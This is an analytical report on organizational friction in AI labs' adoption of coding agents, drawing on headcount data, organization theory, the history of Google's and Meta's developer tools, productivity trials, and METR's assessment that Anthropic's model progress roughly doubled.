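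METR's work at Anthropic is the best outside evidence that labs can keep bottlenecks from stopping their progress. A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. There could still be long review queues, because a lab can speed up while some of its work waits. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic is unusually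 good at removing bottlenecks or hasn't yet reached one it can't remove.

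## How lab size and concentrated talent affect the cost of reorganizing

The Claude Code team took more than six months to let Claude review some of its changes alone. Changing how a whole lab works is harder, because teams depend on one another's habits. It also takes the time of some of the world's best-paid employees, who can easily find another job if they dislike the result.

### How many people the labs employ

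The available headcount figures vary widely in quality. Anthropic's figures come from its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) summarizes. OpenAI's figure comes from a Financial Times report that Reuters relayed in March 2026, and an organization chart by Palazzolo of The Information showed the same number in July. Google DeepMind's two figures are outside estimates, the lower from Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* and the higher from LeadIQ's *Google DeepMind Employee Directory*.

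The figures for the last two labs are older. CNBC reported the size of Meta's AI group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in October 2025. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) counts the people who wrote the five main papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab.

| Lab | Staff | Date | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 5,300 | September 2026 | 5.6 times as many as at the end of 2024 |
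| OpenAI | About 4,500 | July 2026 | Same figure as in March; planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | About 4,000 or 8,500, depending on the estimate | Spring 2026 | Roughly doubled since 2023, by the lower estimate |
| Meta's AI group | Just under 3,000 | October 2025 | Had just cut about 600 jobs |
| DeepSeek | More than 200 authors of papers | January 2025 | Unknown |

Anthropic's staff doubled about every eight months. OpenAI's unchanged figure may mean that hiring stalled or that the July chart reused an old, rounded number. The two estimates for Google DeepMind probably use different definitions of the lab. Revelio Labs counts staff at DeepMind Technologies Ltd., a London-based company, and may miss people Google employs directly.

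Many people at AI labs don't do research. The description of *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview with chief research officer Mark Chen, calls OpenAI a "500-person lab". That is about a ninth of the 4,500 people the company employed a few months later, though the phrase may cover only its core researchers. Reuters reported that most of OpenAI's new hires would go into product development, engineering, research and sales. A lab's total headcount can therefore grow much faster than the number of people whose work has to fit together to train a model. DeepSeek's author list comes closest to a count of research staff, but some of them may have left.

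### What teams save, and what they cost later

A group of n people contains

n(n − 1) / 2

possible pairs. Ten people have 45 and 1,000 people have 499,500. When Anthropic grew from 940 to 5,300 employees, its possible pairs rose from about 441,000 to 14 million, or 32 times as many.

Organizations avoid most of these links by dividing people into teams. If 1,000 people work in 100 teams of ten, there are 4,500 pairs within teams. One contact for each pair of teams adds 4,950 links, for a total of 9,450, less than 2 percent of the original number. A real lab needs even fewer because many of its teams have nothing to discuss with each other.

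This works well until the lab wants to change something all the teams use. Suppose it wants a single record of experiments that agents can search. Each team has its own names for baselines and its own definition of a failed run. If one person from each of 100 teams spent an hour with each of the others to settle the differences, the meetings would take 9,900 working hours, or about five years of one person's time. A ten-person lab could settle everything in a one-hour meeting, which would take ten working hours.

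A large lab would more likely appoint a central group, which could spend an hour with each of the 100 teams and use only 200 working hours. But the group would be writing rules for experiments it doesn't run. It might not learn that two teams use the word "baseline" differently until an agent had compared the wrong results.

Size also has an advantage, because a large lab can build the record with a smaller share of its staff. Fifteen people are 15 percent of a 100-person lab but 0.3 percent of Anthropic. Two engineers built the data agent that thousands of OpenAI employees use. A large lab therefore spends less effort per person on building a tool, but more on getting everyone to use it the same way.

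Agents might let labs avoid the problem by staying small. Anthropic, which hasn't stayed small itself, expects that a 100-person company will increasingly be able to do the work of a 1,000-person one, with each employee on top of "a pyramid of agents". Among 100 people there are 4,950 possible pairs, about 1 percent as many as among 1,000. But the agents have to coordinate too, and Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of agents can neglect problems that a single agent would have fixed.

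### Why reliable procedures are hard to change

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organizations are more likely to survive if they perform reliably and can account for their decisions. Both require doing things in much the same way each time, which makes an organization hard to change. They called this resistance to change structural inertia, and expected it to increase with an organization's age and size and to be strongest in core features such as its goals, lines of authority and main technology.

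A lab's approval process for its main training run is a good example. Because a mistake could waste millions of GPU-hours, the lab wants every change to pass the same tests and be approved by a known group of people. If the run goes wrong, the lab can trace which change caused the problem. To let an agent approve some of these changes, the lab would have to decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes and persuade everyone who relies on the old process that the new one is as safe.

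Hannan and Freeman defined an organization as inert if it reorganizes much more slowly than the conditions around it change. A lab could therefore change in six months what takes a bank three years and still be inert. 梁 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书里的秘密*, reports from Anthropic's filing that models released within the previous six months brought in more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that the average engineer's daily code output that quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter was 8 times. The two figures may not count the same code, but a review process designed in the spring could easily have been unable to handle the volume by autumn.

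Growth may make a young lab easier to reorganize than its size suggests. At least 82 percent of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. These people have had little time to become attached to its old procedures. But they are also less likely to know why a procedure exists, so they may remove a check that was there for a good reason.

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described a different obstacle in *Architectural Innovation* (1990). An architectural innovation changes how the parts of a product work together but leaves the parts mostly unchanged. Established firms often handle it badly because they have organized their teams, and the communication between them, around the old arrangement. Engineers who know their own part very well can fail to notice that its connection to the other parts has changed.

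Henderson and Clark studied the makers of machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Kasper Instruments had succeeded with machines that held a patterned mask against the wafer. The next kind of machine left a tiny gap between the mask and the wafer, and the mechanism that set the gap had to work much more closely with the other parts. When customers complained about Kasper's version, the company's engineers blamed errors in the customers' processing, which had often caused the problems with the older machines. Canon redesigned the whole machine and overtook Kasper.

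A lab could make the same mistake with coding agents, which at first look like a faster way to do one part of an engineer's job. Suppose the team in charge of the GPU scheduler built it for researchers who submit a few long jobs a day, but agents submit hundreds of short ones and cancel many of them. When researchers complain about delays, the scheduler team may tell them to submit fewer jobs, although the real problem is that the scheduler no longer suits the way the lab works. The researchers and the scheduler team can all be very good at their work and still miss this. A small lab, where the same person might run experiments and maintain the scheduler, is more likely to notice the problem.

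### Talent density

Talent density is the share of an organization's staff who are exceptionally able and committed, while talent mass is the total number of such people. Dario Amodei said in November 2024 that "talent density beats talent mass", according to Contrary Research. He said Anthropic had grown from about 300 to 800 people in the first seven or eight months of that year, then deliberately slowed its hiring and reached 900 to 950. Part of his argument was that people who trust their colleagues need fewer rules and procedures to work together.

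If that is right, a lab with high talent density has less to reorganize. It can announce what should change and leave the details to each team. Its staff also learn new tools quickly, and many of them enjoy it. But Anthropic's hiring slowdown didn't last, and headcounts can't show whether the company kept its talent density as it grew more than fivefold.

Revenue per employee is a poor proxy for what each person contributes, because much of it depends on how much computing each person has to work with. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, close to the $7.2 million that *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) gives for Nvidia. But Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.2 billion on personnel.

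Anthropic's staff are also expensive. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) puts the cost at more than $100,000 per person per month, or more than $600 an hour for a month of 160 working hours. An automated code review, at $15 to $25, costs about as much as two minutes of an average employee's time. This gives Anthropic a strong incentive to give work to agents, but it also pays more than $600 for every hour that someone spends learning a new procedure.

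OpenAI's British subsidiary had even higher staff costs, at about £2.3 million each for an average of 110 employees in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). A large part of the expense at both companies is shares rather than cash, so it rises with the company's value and overstates what the labs pay out.

What senior researchers know may matter more than money. Agents can't use their unwritten knowledge until someone records it, and the researchers may not want to help. Ball describes in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* how a brilliant researcher might spend months refining an idea, winning over colleagues and persuading managers to provide computing power. If the lab instead allocated computing power by an automatic score, that researcher would lose influence.

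Researchers who object can leave, because rival labs want them. Ball takes pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars as a sign that talent limits what the labs can do. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) describes senior staff leaving OpenAI over its priorities. An unnamed person familiar with OpenAI's research said work outside the central teams had become "increasingly political". Chen rejected this account and said long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's computing power and investment.

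Those departures were about which research OpenAI favored, not about agents. They show that senior people will leave when a lab changes direction, but there is no comparable evidence that they leave because it changes their tools. A redesign that also changed who chooses the experiments would be closer to the disputes that led people to leave.

### When a redesign pays for itself

Suppose a lab loses 30 percent of its output for 8 weeks while people learn a new way of working. The cost is

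0.30 × 8 = 2.4 weeks of work

If output afterwards is 20 percent higher than before, the lab earns this back in

2.4 / 0.20 = 12 weeks

The lab breaks even 20 weeks after it starts reorganizing. The dip before that point is the same as in the productivity J-curve, but here the question is whether the lab has enough time to recover.

For a group of 100 people, the loss is 240 weeks of one person's work, or about $5.5 million at $100,000 per person per month. Anthropic spent nearly $50 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so the redesign would cost it about as much as three hours of that spending. A frontier lab can easily afford this, but falling several weeks behind a competitor is a more serious problem.

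The number of people in a lab doesn't by itself change how long the lab takes to recover the work it loses in a reorganization. A lab of 1,000 loses ten times as much work as a lab of 100, but it also gains ten times as much afterwards, so it still needs 12 weeks to recover. Size matters if it makes the disruption last longer or the gain smaller. If teams have to wait for one another and the disruption takes 16 weeks instead of 8, the lab loses 4.8 weeks of work and needs 24 weeks to recover it, so it breaks even 40 weeks after the reorganization starts instead of 20.

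A new model could arrive before that and make the redesign obsolete. For example, a lab might train its engineers to divide every project into small tasks for agents, only for the next model to do better with the whole project. If the redesign loses all its value T weeks after it began, the net gain in weeks of work is

0.20 × (T − 8) − 2.4

The lab comes out 1.2 weeks ahead if a new model arrives after 26 weeks, but 0.8 weeks behind if it arrives after 16. A lab that reorganized every 16 weeks would always produce 5 percent less than if it had left its procedures alone, even though each redesign was an improvement.

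The loss is usually smaller than this because some of the work, such as tests and records of experiments, stays useful with the new model. If the lab keeps half of the 20 percent gain, it makes up the missing 0.8 weeks in another 8 weeks and breaks even after 24. A lab that gets new models often should therefore start with changes that don't depend on a particular model.

Timing matters less when the gains are much larger. If the redesign doubled output, the lab would recover its 2.4 weeks of work in 2.4 weeks, well before the next model arrived. Labs also know more than their customers about what the next model can do and when it will be ready. If it is due in two months, a lab can postpone a redesign that a bank, which has no such information, might start the next day.

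### A young lab and a lab inside a large company

Anthropic's founders started the company in 2021 and can change its procedures without asking a parent company. Google DeepMind dates from 2010 and belongs to a company with many other businesses. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, mentions Search, YouTube, Cloud and a Gemini app with more than 950 million monthly users. Google DeepMind has to fit its plans around products that other divisions run, but it also gets access to their customers, Google's computing power and a large supply of engineers.

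Fortune (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of Google's lab in August 2026 and that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run it and report to Pichai. It also reported that some employees thought this moved power towards Google's headquarters in Mountain View. By August, the lab had missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Three of the lab's engineers blamed those delays on a failure to give AI coding enough priority. If they were right, the delays came from a decision about what to work on, and a small lab could have made the same mistake. The decision could also have slowed adoption, because engineers with a weaker coding agent have less reason to change how they work.

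Google DeepMind has also had trouble keeping people. An analysis by the data company Zeki Data, published in Fortune (2026), found that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining technical talent while Google DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta were struggling. Current and former staff said DeepMind's changing identity had made it less attractive to some researchers as Google organized it more tightly. Tighter organization can speed up a redesign, but it may drive away people who joined for the freedom.

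Independent labs also have upheavals. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report in The Verge that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took over more of the company's daily operations in the same month, after several executives left. So a change of leadership doesn't show that a lab suffers from belonging to a large company.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress hadn't sped up significantly. The lab has fewer employees than Anthropic, by Revelio Labs' estimate, so if size is the reason, it must be the size of its parent company, Google. That would matter only where the lab depends on Google's approval, shared code or computing systems. Google is also much older than Anthropic, and Hannan and Freeman's theory would predict more inertia at Google because of both its age and its size, so comparing the two companies can't separate the two effects. The labs also differ in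 their coding agents, products, chips and research aims, and in how they measure progress. Following small and large teams within one lab as they adopted the same model would remove most of these differences.

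## How fast large technology companies adopted earlier developer tools

The history of developer tools at Google, Facebook and Microsoft gives another way to judge how quickly a frontier lab can change. These companies had skilled engineers, their work was software, and they often built their tools themselves or could adapt them. Frontier labs have the same three advantages. Engineers at these companies took up some useful tools within weeks but ignored other working tools for years, so the advantages were not enough to remove organizational friction.

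### The bug-finders that Google's engineers ignored

Static analysis tools look for faults in a program without running it. One of them, FindBugs, searches Java programs for patterns that usually lead to bugs. A small team at Google worked with one of the tool's creators to introduce it to the company's engineers. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three attempts, all of which failed.

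In 2006 a team at Google began running FindBugs every night on all of the company's code and listing the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the list. They had to leave their usual work to visit the dashboard and then sort new warnings from old ones.

The team next picked out the most important warnings by hand and filed bug reports. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers took part in a company-wide week of fixing FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and fixed 640, about one in six of those reviewed. Many of the warnings pointed to real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

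In its third attempt, the team had FindBugs comment on proposed changes during code review. Engineers no longer had to look for warnings, but they saw too many they didn't care about and lost confidence in the tool. They could also hide warnings individually, so two people working on the same code might see different results. Google dropped the comments when it replaced its review software in 2011. By 2014 only 35 developers used FindBugs, and 20 of them used it just once, according to Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues in *Tricorder*.

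Tricorder, the system that finally worked, runs many checks on each proposed change and posts the results in code review. In 2014, more than 18,000 people used it to request at least one correction that its style checker had suggested. Google therefore took about eight years to go from its first dashboard to a bug-finder that most engineers encountered in their daily work. Most of Tricorder's checks were fairly simple, so the difficulty of the analysis doesn't explain the delay.

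Tricorder's team changed what counted as a false alarm. If an engineer saw a warning and did nothing about it, the team counted it as false even if the fault was real. Next to each warning, reviewers could click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and authors could apply a suggested correction. The team tracked

not-useful rate = not useful / (not useful + please fix + apply fix)

for each check. A rate of 10 percent put the check on probation, and above 25 percent the team could switch it off immediately. By January 2018, engineers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, applied about 3,000 corrections and clicked "Not useful" 250 times, which gives a rate of about 3 percent. The real share of unwanted warnings was probably higher, because many people ignore a bad warning without clicking anything.

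Some of the complaints were about correct warnings. One check flagged calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, an engineer reported that the check was wrong, but it was right every time. The engineers hadn't realized that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The complaints stopped after the team added this fact to the warning. An AI reviewer at a lab could similarly lose researchers' trust by raising correct objections that the researchers don't understand.

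### The same tool at a different moment

Facebook had a similar experience with Infer, a static analysis tool it acquired by buying a startup in 2013. At first Infer ran every night on Facebook's Android app code. The Infer team chose 20 to 30 of the issues it found and assigned each to the engineer who seemed best able to fix it. Almost none of the engineers acted on these reports, although the team thought fewer than one in five were false alarms.

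The team then had Infer post comments on new changes during code review, and engineers fixed more than 70 percent of the issues. Facebook later reported a figure of around 80 percent. Infer's analysis and false alarm rate had not changed. Engineers said that they already had the code in mind during review, whereas a report about something else interrupted them. The comments also went to the person who had just written the faulty code, while the nightly reports could reach someone who had never worked on it.

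Some of the difference arose because the two sets of warnings weren't identical. Infer's nightly run covered old code that had often worked well enough for months, while its review comments covered code that nobody had used yet. Bugs that survive testing and review tend to be less serious. Google saw the same effect when it surveyed its developers, who considered 74 percent of the issues flagged while they were building a program to be real problems, but only 21 percent of those flagged in code already in the codebase.

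FindBugs also failed when it commented during code review, so showing warnings at the right time isn't enough to get engineers to use a tool. Tricorder commented at the same stage but produced fewer unwanted warnings, and everyone on a project saw the same ones.

A lab could apply this to agents that check experiments. Suppose an agent notices that a test of Beam's fading push uses last year's training recipe as its baseline. If the agent reports this in a weekly summary, the run will be over and the researcher may already have presented the result. If it comments when the researcher submits the job to the GPU queue, the researcher can correct the baseline in a minute. Moving the comment takes little work and doesn't require a more capable model. Google took years to discover that it had to make such a change, but a lab can learn from Google's experience and have its agents comment at submission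 from the start.

Google later added AI suggestions to code review also. Google Research's *Resolving code review comments with ML* describes a model that proposes the edit a reviewer has asked for, so the code's author only has to approve it. Google forecast that this would save hundreds of thousands of hours a year.

### Code completion before 2025

Most AI coding tools from before 2025 suggested the rest of a line, or the next few lines, and the developer pressed a key to accept. They spread much faster than the bug-finding tools had.

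Google's code completion tool came out of a two-year project. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) reports that more than 10,000 of the company's developers were using it by July 2022. They accepted about a quarter of the one-line suggestions and a third of the longer ones, and the accepted suggestions made up about 3 percent of new code. Their time between one build or test and the next was 6 percent shorter than a control group's.

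Google also made the suggestions more trustworthy by automatically checking them for errors that would stop a program from compiling. In the Go programming language, about 8 percent of suggestions had such errors, and the check removed four fifths of these. Over the first six weeks, developers' acceptance rate for one-line suggestions rose 1.9-fold in languages with the check, compared with 1.3-fold in languages without it.

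Removing bad suggestions raises the acceptance rate by itself, but not by nearly that much. The check removed about 6.4 percent of all suggestions in Go. If developers would have rejected every one of them, the acceptance rate would rise by a factor of only

1 / (1 − 0.064) ≈ 1.07

Tabachnyk and Nikolov presumed that the rest came from growing trust, which is plausible, although the languages may have differed in other ways. Their explanation suggests that a company can win trust faster by filtering out obvious mistakes than by waiting for people to get used to them.

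Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* reports that by 2024 AI was completing 50 percent of code characters and developers were accepting 37 percent of its suggestions. The two reports may count code differently, but the share of AI-written code had clearly grown many times over, while the acceptance rate had risen by half at most. Google's developers were therefore mainly seeing more or longer suggestions, and hadn't become much less selective.

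Meta introduced its tool, CodeCompose, even faster. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company switched it on for a quarter of its developers at a time, one group of programming languages after another. Every developer had it after four weeks in the spring of 2023, and fewer than 1 percent turned it off.

Meta benefited from building the tool in-house. Much of its code is in Hack, a language that Facebook developed and few other companies use. When Meta hid lines of Hack from a publicly available model, the model reproduced 14 percent of them exactly. After further training on Meta's own code, it reproduced 58 percent exactly. A company that bought the public model and couldn't retrain it would have had a much weaker tool.

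The four weeks are how long Meta took to give developers access to CodeCompose. Developers didn't have to opt in, and one enthusiastic user hadn't heard of the tool until it started completing their code. Someone who never accepted a suggestion had little reason to turn it off. The 16,000 developers who saw suggestions accepted 22 percent of them, and the accepted suggestions made up 8 percent of their code. These figures show that most developers tolerated the tool, but not when, or whether, most came to depend on it.

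Even a tool this modest had to fit into people's habits. Some developers complained that CodeCompose and the older auto-complete both used the Tab key, or that CodeCompose suggested functions that didn't exist. When Meta extended it to suggest several lines at once, the suggestions pushed the developer's own code down the screen. Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) call this a "jarring" effect in *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring*. They avoided it by normally showing longer suggestions only when the cursor was at the end of a block of code, where the developer wasn't reading the code that followed.

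The CodeCompose team also had to make the model faster, because a suggestion disappears as soon as the developer types another character. Their changes sped up multi-line suggestions by a factor of 2.5. The share of keystrokes CodeCompose saved nearly doubled, from 9 to 17 percent, when developers got multi-line suggestions as well as single-line ones. Multi-line suggestions made up only 16 percent of the suggestions developers saw but 42 percent of the characters they accepted. As with Tricorder, much of the benefit came from improving how and when developers saw the output.

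### What the controlled trials found

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that a tool saves time, because developers may accept a suggestion and then spend several minutes correcting it. Paradis, Grey and colleagues measured the time directly in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) by asking 96 Google engineers to do the same task in the summer of 2024. A random half could use three AI features, which completed code, adjusted pasted code to its new surroundings and wrote code from English instructions. The engineers had to add a logging service to an unfamiliar change of ten files and 474 lines, then build and test it.

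Participants with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. Adjusted for seniority, hours spent coding and other characteristics, the estimated time saving was 21 percent. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a saving of about 40 percent to a 3 percent increase in time, so the adjusted result could be due to chance. The trial also covered only one task, which had a clear end point, and the company was testing its own tools.

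Engineers who used AI often in their normal work didn't gain significantly more from it during the trial. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate advantage, but the finding is a reason to doubt that practice with these early tools helped much. Practice probably matters more with agents, because using them well means deciding what to delegate and what to check.

Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer tested GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, in longer experiments. Each company gave a random group of developers access before the rest. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments, and outside researchers analyzed the data with colleagues from Microsoft. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports that, across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error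 was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly have been from 6 to 46 percent.

Again, not every developer with access used the tool. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot, and they also gained more from it. At Google, more senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Most lab researchers are experienced, so it matters which pattern holds for agents, but we can't tell from these trials.

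The sizes of the gains agree better than they first appear to. Someone who needs 21 percent less time for each task can do

1 / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 1.27

times as many in the same number of hours, close to the 26 percent from the Copilot experiments. Both results come from tools that helped with typing while developers did everything else, so they are a poor guide to how much agents save.

The Copilot experiments don't reliably show whether companies adopt their own tools more easily. Of the three companies, only Microsoft owns GitHub, but the result from each company was too noisy for a reliable comparison.

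### When agents write most of the code

Agents have since raised the share of AI-written code far beyond what completion tools achieved. In April 2026 the chief executive of Snap, which makes Snapchat, said that AI generated 65 percent of the company's new code. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged.

Snap isn't a frontier lab, so a company can evidently get most of its new code from AI without training the models itself. Its figure appeared in a memo that gave AI as the main reason for about 1,000 layoffs, so the company had a motive to emphasize how much AI was doing. Even so, a high share of AI-written code no longer seems to show that an organization is an exceptional adopter.

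Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that this share is also a poor measure of what a company gains. They use Narayanan's division of software work into deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI compresses only executing, and that deciding and delivering require people to understand the system.

Part of their evidence is that writing code was never the bottleneck. They quote a 2019 review of earlier studies that put its share of developers' time between 9 and 61 percent. Under Amdahl's law, making that part of the job instantaneous would speed up the whole by a factor of between

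1 / (1 − 0.09) ≈ 1.1 and 1 / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 2.6

depending on which study is right. Their strongest evidence is a recent study of 100,000 developers on GitHub. Agents increased the number of lines these developers wrote eightfold, but the number of software releases rose by only 30 percent. A 30 percent gain is what Amdahl's law would predict if writing code had been about 23 percent of the work and had become instantaneous.

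Narayanan and Kapoor also cite records from open-source developers who chose to log their sessions with coding agents. Only 44 percent of the agents' code ended up in the developers' saved changes. These developers may not be typical, but the figure helps explain how so much code can lead to so few additional releases.

They don't expect better models to close the gap, because once a company can hand a decision to AI, its competitors can too, and people's judgment becomes valuable for more complex decisions. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. On this view, even instant and perfect execution would change little, because agents have already removed most of the time execution used to take.

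One difficulty with the argument is that 30 percent could understate the gain. A release can fix a single spelling mistake or contain a year of work, so developers may be putting more into each one. They may also use agents to write tools for themselves that they never release.

Kwa's analysis of Anthropic provides a more fundamental reply. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and other work, so they would produce eight times as much code only if much of it was worth having. In the simplest version of the model,

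research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

where the exponents reflect the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time on coding. If code increases eightfold and the amount of other work stays the same, each researcher's output rises by a factor of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's estimate of uplift, or how many times as much a researcher gets done with AI, stays close to 3 whether or not coding and other work depend heavily on each other. If they do, researchers would have moved much of their time to other work, so AI must have sped up coding about 23-fold to produce eight times as much code. If one can easily replace the other, researchers would have moved most of their time to coding, and AI need only have sped it up about fourfold.

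Kwa's estimate of how much more researchers get done with AI falls when Kwa drops the assumption that all code is alike. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, researchers get about 2.3 to 2.7 times as much done. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job, they get roughly 1.8 to 2.1 times as much done. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times, which counts only the effect of coding agents and would be higher if AI also helps with other parts of research.

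The GitHub study is hard to reconcile with this estimate. The exponent on code in Kwa's formula would have to be about 0.13 instead of 0.5 for an eightfold increase in code to produce only 30 percent more output. Either coding matters much less for releases than Kwa assumes it does for research, or most of the new code is worth little, or releases have become larger. Researchers may well depend on code more than product developers do, because every experiment needs code and nobody has to prepare that code for customers.

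Kwa's conclusion also depends on people choosing sensibly how to spend their time. Kwa points out that the open-source developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had actually slowed them by about 20 percent. Inexperience with the tools partly explains that result, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice. But people who misjudge how much time AI saves could easily write more code than is worth having.

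Willison objects to a different part of the argument. He finds that AI helps with deciding and verifying as well as writing code. But he agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that his value depends on how deeply he understands the problems and the agents' solutions. If many engineers have the same experience, the work of deciding and verifying will shrink too, though probably more slowly than the work of writing code.

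For software companies, the GitHub study is the better evidence because it counts the releases developers delivered, while Kwa infers the benefit from the amount of code. It is weaker evidence about labs, because a failed experiment that rules out a bad idea can be valuable but never becomes a release.

### Where the precedent fits research in a lab

The older tools are a useful guide to labs in several ways:

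- **Expertise and light regulation don't guarantee quick adoption.** *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* gives two reasons to expect AI companies to automate their research early: the work isn't heavily regulated, and the companies know it well and have internal data to train on. Google had the same advantages when its engineers ignored FindBugs.
- **Giving people a tool takes much less time than changing their work.** Meta could switch on CodeCompose for everyone in four weeks because developers kept their old routines. A lab can give everyone a new model just as quickly, but not a new way to approve experiments.
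- **People who use a tool can help to improve it.** Of Tricorder's 146 analyzers in January 2018, engineers outside its team had contributed 125. Researchers at a lab could likewise write checks for the mistakes they know best, such as an unfair baseline in their own field.

In other ways, research with agents is different:

- **Agents can do some of the work of adoption.** Before Google made a new check compulsory, a team had to correct every existing violation in the codebase and get each project's owners to approve the changes. A lab can have agents write such corrections and explain them to the owners, which would shorten the preparation.
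- **Agents' work takes longer to judge.** A developer can accept or reject a line of code in a second, but checking an experiment can take an expert days.
- **Labs put more pressure on their staff to adopt.** Google's managers generally didn't require engineers to use static analysis, so its makers had to persuade them. OpenAI set a public deadline for an AI research intern. Such goals can get people to use agents sooner, but may also lead them to use agents where they don't help.
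- **The gains can feed back into the tool.** Code completion helped Google's engineers with all kinds of products, few of which made code completion better. A lab's agents work directly on the next model, so even a modest gain can help produce a more capable agent.

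## Whether adoption has made AI progress faster

A lab could use AI agents heavily for a year and improve its models no faster than before if organizational friction cancelled most of the benefit. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far to check whether this has happened. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with a clear standard of success.

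### A doubling at Anthropic

METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so random variation between models probably doesn't explain the increase. The choice of method matters more. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

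METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the speedup is 1.9, the other 20 percent of the increase would have brought Anthropic to

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

times its old pace, and AI added the rest. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

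These figures make it unlikely that friction cancels most of the benefit, but they don't show that friction was small, because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have progressed without it. The public report lacks the evidence that could help most, because Anthropic redacted material including details of bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. Bot Mutiny adds that METR gave no figures for separate stages of training. The public therefore can't tell whether waiting for chips, reviewers or something else slowed work at Anthropic.

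METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free tokens that it used mostly for data analysis. But as Lorica notes, METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies later if it criticizes redactions.

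Anthropic had described the speedup more cautiously in its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said the effect on its research was significant but short of a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate slightly under two, which it thought was probably too high, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

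METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic said in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing of November 10, the company said it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

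### Whether something else changed in late 2025

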